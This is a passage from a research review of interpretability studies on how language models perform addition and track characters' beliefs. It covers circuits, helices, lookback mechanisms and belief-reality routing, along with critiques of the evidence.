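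This doesn't explain everything in the earlier study. Zhong and colleagues measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how independent the right answer's score is of the distance between a and b. The pizza network scored 0.17 and the clock network 0.85. So the two networks may begin the same way but differ in what they do with the averaged points.

### A shared plan for modular addition

In an earlier paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, an overlapping group (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argued that all these circuits follow one abstract algorithm. They compared it to the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, many numbers below 91 leave remainder 3 when divided by 7, but only one of them, 10, also leaves remainder 10 when divided by 13.

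The theorem applies only when the modulus splits into smaller factors, and 113 is prime, but the circles provide an approximate substitute. On the circle with k = 14, the neighbors of 50 are 42 and 58, because eight steps almost complete a turn. A neuron tuned to this circle might be active when the answer is 34, 42, 50, 58 or 66. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset. A neuron tuned to another circle is active for a different group that also contains the right answer. The output adds up the evidence from all the circles, and the right answer receives the most.

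McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of circles needed for a clear winner grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and they found the same growth in trained networks. When they replaced the neurons in one- to four-layer networks with simple waves, accuracy usually stayed at 100 percent. In deeper transformer layers, they had to allow waves in a + b as well as in a and b.

On this view, the clock and the pizza carry out the same plan differently, much as two programs can search a graph in the same order but store their lists differently. The plan makes a testable prediction about the number of circles, but it is broad enough to cover almost any method that combines several periodic clues. It also leaves open how a network gets from a and b to a group of candidates for their sum, which is the step where the clock and the pizza differ.

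### Rotation in pretrained models

Ordinary sums don't return to zero at a fixed number, so a language model needs more than circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models solved 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 percent of them, respectively. In each model, the activations for numbers were close to a combination of a straight line and four circles. Larger numbers lie further along the line, and the circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the combination with four circles a generalized helix.

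To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, the researchers ran it on a problem with the wrong first number and replaced the activation at that number with the fitted helix's value for the right one. This raised the raw score of the right answer by up to 7.21, compared with up to 8.34 when they copied in the model's real activation. A curve built from powers of the number, with as many terms as the helix, raised the score by only 3.09, and a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal role.

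They then traced the computation through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 use them to build a helix for a + b, and layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into an answer. The table shows how much of the relevant effect each part of this account recovered.

| What Kantamneni and Tegmark put into GPT-J | What they compared it with | Share recovered |
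|---|---|---|
| the fitted helix for the first number | the real activation | 86% |
| 20 attention heads | all 448 heads | 84% |
| 11 MLP layers | all 28 MLP layers | 95% |
| fitted waves as inputs to the top 1 percent of neurons | the real inputs to the same neurons | about 75% |

These shares measure different things, and none of them measures the addition itself. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect the model uses the trigonometric identities, but they could not isolate the step that turns the helices for a and b into the helix for a + b. A stored table of small sums could also produce a helix for the result. The helix for a + b also had a weaker effect in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models. For division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, the helix did worse than a general-purpose summary of the activations with the same number of dimensions.

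### Two paths to 95

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. The model is closed, but they could intervene on it because they work at Anthropic. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so they trained a substitute for the model's MLP layers that uses features, units that are active on few inputs and often have a recognizable meaning. They used the substitute to form hypotheses about which features led to an answer, then tested such hypotheses by changing the features' activity in the original model.

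For 36 + 59, Lindsey and colleagues found several parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum. Features for "add something near 57" and "add something near 36 to something near 60" lead to a feature for "the sum is near 92". Another path computes the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together the paths produce 95. The researchers describe the feature for 6 and 9 as an entry in a lookup table, and they note that many people have also memorized the sums of one-digit numbers.

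When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it answered that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the computation again for this conversation and found the same features as before. Their explanation is that the model learned to describe addition from explanations in its training data, while training separately shaped how it adds. Anyone who took the answer as evidence of column addition would therefore have been wrong about the model's method.

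The same lookup feature is active in text with no plus sign. In a list of academic references, it helped predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The feature was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period of 38 or 39 minutes that began at minute 6 had to end at minute 45. A model that had only memorized arithmetic exercises would not be expected to use them this way, so the finding is evidence of a more general ability to add, even though that ability relies partly on a stored table.

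Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they present are successes. The substitute model reproduces the original imperfectly, so the diagram could be missing a carrying step that the substitute failed to capture.

### Rival accounts or two levels of description

The circles can reproduce both paths. On a circle with ten positions, 36 lies at 216 degrees and 59 at 324 degrees. The angles add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5. An estimate that the sum lies between 90 and 99 then leaves only 95.

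An estimate of that form would already include the carry, since the tens digits 3 and 5 add up to only 8. The feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku represents a looser condition, that the sum is near 92. If the sum also ends in 5, the best candidate is 95, which is 3 away from 92, while 85 is 7 away. The model doesn't need a separate carrying step as long as its estimate is off by less than 5.

The rough estimate could come from the straight line or from the circle with 100 positions. On that circle, 36 and 59 lie at 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, which add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95. In principle this circle is enough to find the sum, but its neighboring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart, so an error of 11 degrees turns 95 into 92. The circle with ten positions corrects such errors because its neighbors are 36 degrees apart.

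The same reading can apply to the neuron rules that Nikankin and colleagues found. A neuron that responds to even results follows a wave that repeats every 2 numbers, and one that responds to results with remainder 3 after division by 5 follows a wave that repeats every 5. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 contributes to the estimate. On this reading, the rules describe individual neurons and rotation describes what they compute together, so the model's addition can be both "a bag of heuristics" and "an algorithm".

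This reconciliation works only if the rules cover the range of problems evenly and without gaps, because the equations for rotation apply equally to all numbers. All three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark tested did worse on larger numbers. The equations alone do not predict this, but an estimate that gets noisier as numbers grow might explain it.

A model may also use several methods at once. Beckmann and Queloz argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that general circuits and simpler heuristics coexist in the same model, and that using such different mechanisms in parallel is one way language models differ from human thinkers. Kantamneni and Tegmark also allow that rotation could be one of several methods.

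Part of the disagreement may come from the tools. Researchers who fit waves to neurons will describe waves, and those who train features to be active on few inputs are more likely to find separate entries in a table. Work on modular multiplication shows how much the choice of description can matter. Networks trained on this task seemed to use nearly every frequency, which suggested a less orderly method than for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this impression to an analysis designed for addition. Modulo a prime, every number except 0 is a power of one fixed number, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, and their product is 3⁵, which is 5. When the analysis orders the numbers by exponent, it finds only a few frequencies, as it does for addition.

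### Carries and longer numbers

Many newer models write numbers digit by digit, so they have to anticipate carries even in short sums.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied how Qwen3-4B adds three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model represents the carry into a column as a continuous quantity, a weighted sum of the columns to its right in which each column counts a tenth as much as the one to its left. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9 and the units digits to 12, so the quantity for the hundreds column is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02, which rounds down to a carry of 1. If the model's estimate is 0.03 too low, it rounds down to 0 and the answer begins with 3 instead of 4.

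This account predicts that digits are most often off by 1 when the quantity is close to a whole number, and Wen and colleagues observed that pattern. They also decoded the quantity from the model's last layer and used it, along with the decoded column sum, to correct wrong digits. Most of this evidence comes from probes, so it is stronger evidence that the model represents a continuous carry than that the model uses it.

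It also suggests another reading of Yan's carry-detection probes. A carry occurs in the addition of two numbers exactly when Wen and colleagues' quantity reaches 1, so such a probe could succeed on a model that only estimates size. Yan also reports that probes could identify the sum by layer 19 but its individual digits only in later layers. The candidate sums lay in narrow ranges such as 500 to 509, where they differ only in the last digit, so the result shows when the digits become readable in a form that works across many sums. The model may compute the digits earlier, so the result does not establish that it reverses the order of column addition.

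In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) used distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation before a swap, to find 22 directions in a late layer of Gemma4-12B that control the answer. Swapping these before the model wrote anything produced the intended number in 69 to 86 percent of cases, depending on the task. The model writes numbers one digit at a time, so 52 is a 5 followed by a 2, and thirteen of the directions have almost no effect on the next digit. When two results shared their first digit, as 52 and 57 do, swapping only these thirteen left the first digit unchanged and changed the second as predicted in 77.6 percent of cases. The model had therefore computed both digits before it wrote the first.

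The directions also depended on whether the problems were typed or shown as pictures. When Juan and colleagues applied directions learned from one format to the other, the directions recovered on average only 53 percent of the effect. A single rotation and rescaling raised this to 91 percent, so the numbers had the same arrangement in both formats but lay along different directions.

Waves explained little of this arrangement. The 11 directions that best matched them recovered 23 percent of the full effect in Gemma4-12B, compared with 84 percent in Llama3.1-8B. Rotation may therefore matter more in some models than in others. But the measurement in Gemma4-12B comes from layer 43 of 48, so the model could still use waves in earlier layers and convert the result into another form before writing it.

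### Experiments that would separate the accounts

The rotation and lookup-table accounts differ on how the model computes the last digit. A table's entry for 6 + 9 plays no part in computing 7 + 8, whereas the trigonometric identities use the same products of cosines and sines for every sum. A researcher could find the components that matter most for numbers ending in 6 and 9, remove them, and test the model on all 100 combinations of last digits. The errors should be mostly confined to 6 + 9 and 9 + 6 if the model uses a table, but should extend to other pairs if it uses rotation, especially those such as 7 + 8 whose angles add up to the same position. Both analyses would have to use the same model, since the evidence for the table comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku and the most detailed evidence for rotation comes from GPT-J.

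Baeumel and colleagues' carry test, which swaps the units from 7 + 5 into 347 + 231 = 578, favored answers such as 572 over the 582 of column addition. Choosing the number ending in 2 nearest to 578 would also give 582, but only narrowly, because 582 is 4 away and 572 is 6 away. Swapping the units from 9 + 9 into 340 + 231 = 571 could show more clearly where the tens digit comes from, since each account then predicts a different answer.

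| How the model gets the tens digit | 347 + 231 with units from 7 + 5 | 340 + 231 with units from 9 + 9 |
|---|---|---|
| column addition with a carry | 582 | 588 |
| a separate mechanism for the tens digit | 572 | 578 |
| the number with the right last digit nearest to an estimate | 582 | 568 |

The existing result favors a separate mechanism for the tens digit in Llama 3 8B, at least for three-digit sums. That is hard to reconcile with an estimate as loose as "near 92", unless Llama and Claude 3.5 Haiku add differently. A conclusive test would need many problems of the second kind. Only about half of the units swaps in Llama worked, and the neurons for the units digit may also carry some information about the size of the number.

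## How Llama models keep track of what characters believe

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) examines whether models solve theory-of-mind tasks systematically or by superficial statistical association. Unlike column addition, belief tracking has no textbook procedure, so the researchers had to propose one before they could test for it. In three open-weight models, they found a systematic procedure that labels the people and things in a story by their order of appearance and uses these labels to look up the answer.

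### Two characters and two containers

Interchange interventions need pairs of stories that differ in one element and still make sense, which existing tests rarely provide. BigToM, a benchmark of true-belief and false-belief stories, includes a story in which someone opens a gate and releases floodwater. If the gate stays closed in the altered version, the rest of the story no longer makes sense.

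Prakash and colleagues therefore built their own dataset, CausalToM, by filling four templates with 103 names, 21 objects and 23 contents. In a typical story, Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and Carla then fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to answer a question about what one character believes is in one of the containers.

In the condition without visibility, neither character knows what the other has done. Bob believes that the bottle contains beer, but if asked what Bob believes the cup contains, the model should answer "unknown". In the condition with visibility, two more sentences state that Bob can observe Carla's actions and that Carla cannot observe his. The right answer about Bob and the cup is now "coffee", while the answer about Carla and the bottle is still "unknown". The prompt also states that a character forms a belief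 only by performing an action or observing it, and that the model should answer "unknown" if the character has no belief.

Prakash and colleagues tested 15 models and analyzed the three that got more than 80 percent right both with and without visibility. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 95 percent without visibility and 92 percent with it, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct scored 88 and 97 percent, and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored 96 and 91 percent. Each intervention experiment used 80 pairs of stories, limited to items that the model answered correctly. The layer numbers below are for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers and was the model they studied in most detail.

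### How a lookback works

In what Prakash and colleagues call a lookback, the model copies one piece of information to two positions in the text. The copy at the earlier position is the address, and next to it is the payload, the information to be retrieved. The copy at the later position is the pointer. If the pointer matches the address, an attention head brings the payload to the later position, much as a cloakroom attendant finds a coat by matching the owner's ticket to the one pinned to the coat.

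The head matches the pointer to an address by ordinary attention. It converts the pointer into a list of numbers q and each address into a list k, both of length d. It weights each earlier position in proportion to exp(q · k / √d), where q · k is the sum of the products of corresponding entries. If the exponent is 6 for the matching address and 1 for the other, the matching position gets about 148 times as much weight, so nearly everything the head retrieves comes from that position.

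Prakash and colleagues suggest that training might produce this arrangement because a model processes text from left to right. When it reaches "beer", it has no information about which question will follow, and storing an address next to the drink keeps the drink available for many possible questions.

In CausalToM, the ticket numbers are ordering IDs, labels that mark a character, container or drink as the first or second of its kind. Bob is character 1 because the story mentions him first, whatever his name. The table shows how the model processes the question "What does Bob believe the bottle contains?"

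| Step | What the model holds | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| labeling | Bob is character 1 and the bottle is container 1; Carla is character 2 and the cup is container 2 | 20–34 |
| storing addresses | at "beer": the address (character 1, container 1) and the payload "drink 1"; at "coffee": the address (character 2, container 2) and the payload "drink 2" | 33–38 |
| forming the pointer | at the last position: (character 1, container 1), copied from "Bob" and "bottle" in the question | by 34 |
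| binding lookback | at the last position: "drink 1", retrieved from "beer" | 34–52 |
| answer lookback | at the last position: the word "beer" | 52–56 |

The binding lookback retrieves only the label "drink 1". In the answer lookback, the model uses this label as a new pointer, matches it to a copy at "beer", and retrieves the word itself as the payload.

If the question is about Bob and the cup, the pointer is (character 1, container 2), which matches neither address, and the model answers "unknown". There is little explanation of how the model gets from a failed match to this answer. The published pseudocode has a branch for each address the pointer could match, but none for when it matches neither.

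### An answer that neither story had produced

The most informative experiment tests the answer lookback. In the original story, Bob fills the bottle with beer, Carla fills the cup with coffee, and the model correctly answers "coffee" when asked about Carla and the cup. A second story reverses the order and changes the drinks. Carla first fills the cup with tea, then Bob fills the bottle with another new drink, so the answer to the same question is "tea". Prakash and colleagues copied the residual stream at the last position, the colon after "Answer", from the second run into the original one, one layer at a time. The model's answer after each copy depends on what that position carries.

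| What the copied activation carries | Answer in the original story |
|---|---|
| nothing relevant to the question | coffee |
| the names "Carla" and "cup" | coffee |
| the label "drink 1" | beer |
| the word "tea" | tea |

The copied activation made the model answer "beer" at layers 34 to 52 and "tea" after layer 56, in all 80 pairs for the latter. In the middle layers, the last position holds a label for the first drink in the story. It holds the drink itself only in later layers.

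Surface association would not predict "beer". A model that links Carla, the cup and a drink because the words occur close together would favor "coffee" in the original story and "tea" in the second. "Beer" does not occur in the second story, and in the original it goes with the other character and container. It is hard to see why the copied activation would lead to "beer" unless it specified a place in a sequence but not what was in that place.

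Two further results make it unlikely that the model answered "beer" merely because the copying disturbed it away from "coffee" and the original story contained only one other drink. First, copying only a learned subset of directions in the activation had the same effect as copying all of it. Second, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct showed the same mechanism in stories with three characters, three containers and three drinks, where a disturbed model would have had two wrong drinks to choose from.

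### Changing one half of the ticket

The account also predicts when an intervention should have no effect. Prakash and colleagues copied the activations at the characters and containers from a story in which their order is reversed. The address and the pointer are both derived from these activations, so both should change, still match each other and lead to the same drink. The model did give the same drink. When the researchers repeated the experiment but kept the activations at the two drinks fixed, the addresses stayed the same and only the pointer changed. The model then gave the other drink, with the effect appearing in layers 20 to 34.

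Prakash and colleagues also changed the addresses on their own. They ran a version of the story with its two sentences in the opposite order, then copied the activations at "beer" and "coffee" into the same words in the original. The words stayed the same, but each now had the other's address and label. Doing this in layers 33 to 38 switched the answer from "coffee" to "beer".

The same logic helps explain the visibility condition. When the story says that Bob can observe Carla, the model seems to form a visibility ID in that sentence. One copy stays there as an address, and another goes to the question as a pointer. Matching the two retrieves information about Carla, which lets the model answer "coffee" when asked what Bob believes is in the cup.

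To test this visibility lookback, the researchers used pairs of stories that differed in whether one character could observe the other. Copying the activations of the visibility sentence from one story to the other changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the correct drink when done at layers 10 to 23. Copying the activations of the question and answer had this effect only after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, neither worked alone, but copying both together did. This is what we would expect if the model has to match an address in one place with a pointer in another.

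It is less certain what the visibility lookback retrieves. Prakash and colleagues speculate that it retrieves the observed character's ordering ID, because blocking attention from the second visibility sentence to earlier sentences interfered with the effect. With only two characters, however, a cruder payload, such as a signal that the other character counts too, would lead to the same answers. Stories with three characters could distinguish these possibilities, but none of the three models solved them consistently in the visibility condition, so the researchers could test these stories only in the condition without visibility.

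### Binding without beliefs

Prakash and colleagues claim "strong evidence for a systematic solution to belief tracking". The evidence that the solution is systematic is good, since the procedure uses labels that do not depend on particular names, containers or drinks. It is less clear that the procedure tracks beliefs. In the stories without visibility, "What does Bob believe the bottle contains?" has the same answer as "What did Bob put in the bottle?", so the model can answer both questions by finding the drink that goes with Bob and the bottle.

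Researchers call this matching of things that belong together "binding", and had already studied it in stories without beliefs. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) found that models mark an entity and its attribute with related vectors, called binding IDs. The ordering IDs come from *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2024), which found them in a task where the model only had to give an entity's attribute.

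Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied the same kind of retrieval in sentences such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" across nine models and ten tasks, and found that order is only part of the mechanism. In lists of 20 such pairs or triples, one Gemma model relied on order near the beginning and end, but order accounted for only about 20 percent of its behavior in the middle. There the model also used the word in the question to find its partner, or a pointer directly to the answer word. The ordering procedure in CausalToM may therefore be typical of very short stories. Prakash and colleagues analyzed only stories with two or three characters, so their results don't establish whether Llama-3-70B-Instruct would use these other routes to track beliefs in a longer one.

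Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, tested more directly whether belief has its own mechanism. They gave models of about 3 billion parameters short texts in which a cup has one color in reality and another in a painting, in someone's belief, in the past or in a hypothetical situation. They used distributed alignment search to find directions that controlled which color the model reported for one of these contexts, then applied the same directions to the others. Swaps along these directions changed the answer in roughly 80 to 90 percent of cases, compared with 28 to 38 percent for random directions. Belief was no more separate from the hypothetical context than other contexts were from one another.

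These texts state the belief outright, so the experiment tests how a model stores a belief, not how it infers one from what somebody saw. The visibility lookback, which is involved in that inference, is the best candidate for a mechanism specific to belief. Weaker models have the most trouble with this step. The base version of Qwen2.5-14B fell from 87 percent without visibility to 43 percent with it, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 72 to 31 percent. Evidently, a model can bind a drink to a person without being able to work out what an observer knows.

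But even this step might not be about minds. From "Bob can observe Carla's actions", the model learns that information about Carla also counts for Bob, and it would learn much the same from "Bob's folder includes the files in Carla's folder". The prompt makes the problem worse by stating that observing an action produces a belief. A model can apply this as an arbitrary rule, so the test cannot show whether it would have connected seeing with believing on its own.

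To test whether a process is specific to belief, psychologists compare false-belief stories with false-photograph stories, in which a picture rather than a person gives an outdated version of a scene. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) uses this contrast to look for components of language models involved in theory of mind. Prakash and colleagues report no such comparison for CausalToM, but a researcher could make one by replacing Bob and Carla with two cameras, one of which also receives the other's recordings. If visibility activations from the stories about people worked equally well in the stories about cameras, the mechanism would not be specific to belief.

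A model that uses general-purpose machinery to track beliefs could still have a real ability to track them. People may also use ordinary memory to keep track of who knows what. Whether the machinery is general-purpose matters less than whether it can keep a character's belief separate from the facts when the two conflict.

### False beliefs and other stories

CausalToM does not test false beliefs. Each character fills one container and nobody changes the contents afterwards, so a character either knows what a container holds or has no belief about it. The right answer is always the true contents or "unknown". In the Sally-Anne task, by contrast, Sally has a belief that has become false. A model that always treated beliefs as either true or absent could get a perfect score on CausalToM and still fail the Sally-Anne task.

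This limitation goes beyond one dataset. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) notes that earlier mechanistic studies of pretrained models examined fixed bindings in natural language, such as which box contains an apple, but not how a model updates those bindings when something changes.

Prakash and colleagues examined false beliefs in BigToM, though only in Llama-3-70B-Instruct and with fewer kinds of intervention. In one pair of unrelated stories, the right answers were "almond milk", the second of two possibilities in its story, and "thrilling plot", the first of two in the other. Copying the last position's activation from the plot story into the milk story at layers 33 to 51 changed the answer from "almond milk" to "oat milk", the first possibility in the milk story. Copying it after layer 59 changed the answer to "thrilling plot". The visibility interventions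 also gave a pattern like the one in CausalToM. The paired stories for these interventions differed in whether the character's belief was true or false, and the intervention switched the answer to the other possibility.

These results suggest that the lookbacks are not an artifact of the restaurant template. The directions that carried the labels in BigToM seemed to encode the same information as those in CausalToM, but they differed considerably. Juan and colleagues found a similar difference between typed and pictured sums, where a rotation and rescaling aligned the two sets of directions. Prakash and colleagues do not establish whether the same is true of belief stories, and they call the BigToM evidence preliminary. The model may apply one procedure in two formats, or it may have learned similar procedures separately for different kinds of text.

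Restricting the experiments to correct answers matters less here than it did for Pythia's arithmetic, because the three selected models solve most of the items. But the experiments don't show what goes wrong in the remaining 3 to 12 percent, or in the 12 models that scored too low to be included. In two of the three selected models, Prakash and colleagues copied only whole activations and did not search for the directions that carry each label.

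The questions in CausalToM also cover only what a character believes about a container, not what one character thinks another believes. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent frontier models on stories in which each additional layer of belief depends on a separate event. When the models had to answer directly, their average accuracy fell from 73.5 percent for one layer to 20 percent for four. People also found these questions hard when they could not reread the stories.

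Prakash and colleagues describe their work as a step toward reverse-engineering theory-of-mind reasoning and caution that the mechanisms are not evidence of conscious reasoning. They say they have mapped how models process partial knowledge and false beliefs "in a set of simple stories". The interventions on CausalToM support the claim about partial knowledge well, but only the preliminary BigToM experiments support the claim about false beliefs. A more direct test would put a false belief and the fact it contradicts into the same story. Steele and colleagues do this in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) and look for the step that selects between the two.

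## Separating belief from reality: a study with controls and interventions

Steele and colleagues directly tested whether a model distinguishes belief from reality by using texts that state both a belief and the fact that contradicts it, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then completes one of three sentences. The correct color is blue after "Anna thinks the cup is" and red after "In fact the cup is". The third sentence, "The cup is", shows which color the model gives by default. The restaurant stories used to study lookbacks contained no conflict between belief and reality.

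### Two colors in random order

A model that repeats the last color it read would answer every question about reality correctly if the sentence about reality always came last. Steele and colleagues therefore randomized the sentence order and compared accuracy between the two orders. They did the same in a related task, in which Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, Carol sees only Anna, and the model has to complete "Carol thinks the cup is". Pythia-2.8B was half as accurate when the painter Carol saw went first as when that painter went second, which showed that the model was mostly repeating the last color.

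When a prompt mentions two colors, the model also can't succeed just by copying the only color it sees. The clearest example comes from a task about beliefs about beliefs. Ben thinks a cup is blue, Anna knows it is really red, and the model has to complete "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is" with "blue". A model with 3 billion parameters scored 94 percent when the prompt mentioned only one color, which alone would have made it look competent, but 28 percent when the prompt mentioned both. Choosing between the two colors at random would have given 50 percent. The model scored lower because it tended to give the real color.

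Base models, which have no training in following instructions, needed a few solved examples before they answered questions about reality reliably. Solved examples can teach a new shortcut, such as repeating whatever color follows "In reality", so these used different verbs and sentence patterns from the test items. With these examples, the base models chosen for the interventions correctly answered 82 to 98 percent of the belief questions and at least 97 percent of the reality questions.

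The study does not rule out that a model uses a simple shortcut, taking the color from the sentence that shares a name with the question. Anna's name appears in the sentence about her belief and in the question about it, but not in the sentence about reality. Naming her in the sentence about reality too, as in "In reality Anna's cup is red", would make this shortcut fail.

### One slot for stated and inferred beliefs

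Steele and colleagues call Anna's belief asserted, because the text states it, and Carol's belief derived, because the model has to infer it from what she saw. They used distributed alignment search to find a small set of directions in the activations that controls the color in each case. Swapping the component along these directions between a "blue" text and a "red" text changes the answer from blue to red.

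They then applied the directions learned from asserted beliefs to derived ones, and vice versa. On a scale where 0 is the effect of random directions and 1 is the full effect on the kind of belief used for training, transfer in base models ranged from 0.74 to 0.97. These models apparently store the color in much the same way whether they have read the belief or inferred it. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, transfer was less even, at 0.47 from asserted to derived beliefs and 0.89 from derived to asserted.

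Derived and asserted beliefs still depend on different parts of the text. When the researchers changed which painter Carol saw, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer in 99 percent of cases. Adding a sentence about who saw what to an asserted belief changed none of the Qwen models' answers and 5 percent of Mistral-7B's. These behavioral controls show that derived beliefs depend on what the text says a character saw, but they do not identify which components make the inference. Steele and colleagues attribute the inference to a lookback but do not locate it in their own models.

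The directions that control the model's answer about the color Anna believes the cup is (blue) also control its answer about the cup's real color (red). In the three main base models, directions trained on belief questions kept 89 to 95 percent of their effect when applied to reality questions. For directions trained on reality questions and applied to belief questions, the lowest figure was 85 percent, in OLMo-2-7B. Steele and colleagues conclude that the directions form a general slot for a color and don't encode whether that color is believed or real.

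Only the slot, meaning the directions that control the color, lacks a mark separating belief from reality. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a probe on the activation at the color word classified without error whether the word belonged to the sentence about belief or the one about reality. The information is therefore present at the same position, outside those directions. The model may well use it, because it must somehow select the right color at the question.

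### A router at the question

Steele and colleagues intervened at the last word of the question to find the step that selects between belief and reality. Suppose the model has read about Anna's cup and has to complete "The cup is", which it usually completes with "red". The researchers take an activation from another text, in which someone believes a bowl is green, and copy its component along a learned set of directions into the activation at the last word. The color the model then outputs depends on what these directions encode.

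| What the copied directions carry | Answer about Anna's cup |
|---|---|
| nothing relevant | red |
| the color in the other text | green |
| a choice of belief over reality | blue |

The answer was blue, never green, in every case and every model tested. Directions copied from a text about a real color had the opposite effect and switched the answer to "Anna thinks the cup is" from blue to red. Steele and colleagues call these directions a router because they determine which color the model reads out but do not supply the color themselves.

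The directions for belief and those for reality are largely separate. When the researchers used one set for the other's task, it always recovered less than 30 percent of the effect, the limit they had set before testing Mistral and OLMo. But the router for belief may not be specific to minds. Steele and colleagues studied paintings, hypotheticals and other contexts, and found that directions learned for one of these also worked for belief. The router may separate what a text presents as real from what it presents in any other way.

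The texts about Anna state the reality as well as the belief. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) report experiments, run by an AI system, in which the model has to supply the reality from its own knowledge. In one example, the text says that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, and the model has to supply the fact that it is in New Jersey. Setting one attention head in Pythia-1B to zero reduced accuracy on questions about beliefs from 86 to 34 percent, while accuracy on the facts remained at 71 percent. Removing three other heads reduced accuracy on the facts from 78 to 21 percent and raised accuracy on the beliefs to 100 percent.

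Wang and colleagues interpret these as separate heads for attributed beliefs and for facts. However, the example about James mentions only one city, so a model can answer the belief question by copying it. Some of the heads might simply copy from the text, while others recall facts from training. A version that also mentioned New Jersey would help distinguish these interpretations, for the same reason that the cup texts need two colors.

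### What each check excludes

Distributed alignment search looks for directions that produce the predicted answers, so finding some is weak evidence that the model normally uses them. If the alignment map is unrestricted, such a search can match any network to any algorithm. Steele and colleagues took four precautions.

The researchers allowed only linear maps, which select directions in the activations and cannot perform elaborate computations. This rules out the most extreme kind of false match, but the selected directions could still affect the answer through a path the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for? (2023)* explains how that can happen. One direction may vary with the information of interest but have no effect on the output, while another could affect the output but hardly varies on ordinary inputs. Swapping values along a combination of the two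 can push the activation along the second direction to an unusual value and change the answer as predicted.

The comparison with random directions rules out effects that any swap of the same size would have. In the study of other contexts, copying a single random direction in Qwen2.5-3B produced the predicted answer in 58 percent of cases. A direction calculated from average activations also reached 58 percent, which could be mistaken for partial success without the random baseline. A learned direction reached 88 percent. But random directions have not been trained to change the answer, so the comparison cannot rule out that training found a path the model does not normally use.

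Steele and colleagues also rely on which directions transfer to other tasks. Directions trained only on belief questions also worked on reality questions, which would be surprising if they had only fitted the training task. The separation of the two routers is less informative, because two sets of directions that worked for unrelated, accidental reasons would also fail at each other's task.

In the most convincing check, the researchers removed the router's directions while the model processed ordinary text, without copying in any activations. In OLMo-2-7B, accuracy fell from 96 percent to zero on belief questions and from 100 to 2 percent on reality questions. Removing the other router or the same number of random directions made almost no difference. Removing the router should have changed little if the model did not use it on normal inputs. Removal can create unusual activations, but the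 answers shifted toward the competing color, which general damage would not explain.

This check covers the router in two model families. The slot has no corresponding test, so the evidence that models normally use it is weaker. Another control failed in the Qwen models. Copying belief directions into a question that already asks about belief should change nothing, but it disrupted some answers. Steele and colleagues trace this to slightly abnormal activations from the other text, which is another reason to give the removal experiment more weight than the swaps.

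### Few templates and a shortcut for nested beliefs

The texts come from a few templates, and the answer is nearly always a color. One replication with materials instead of colors gave similar results for the slot. The main interventions cover models with 7 and 14 billion parameters because the 3-billion-parameter models failed the basic task. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model met the accuracy requirements for both questions on only one of five samples of texts, while the 14-billion-parameter version met them on all five.

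The findings about beliefs about beliefs are preliminary. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the directions that control a simple belief also controlled what Anna thinks Ben thinks, with 90 percent of their original effect. Steele and colleagues take this to mean that the model uses the same slot for both. But in their example, what Anna thinks Ben believes is the same as what Ben believes, so a model can ignore Anna and still answer correctly.

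A study by You and colleagues shows how common this problem is. In ToMi, a widely used benchmark, only 36 percent of the questions about one character's view of another's belief depend on separate events for the two layers. On questions built to require both layers, four recent frontier models answered an average of 44.6 percent correctly, whereas the frontier models in Steele and colleagues' test made no errors. When two open-weight models answered incorrectly, they mostly gave the belief of the last person named, as a model that ignores Anna would.

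Steele and colleagues used a text with three different colors to look for a separate router for nested beliefs. They found one only in the base version of Qwen2.5-14B.

### Forty-one models and the word "thinks"

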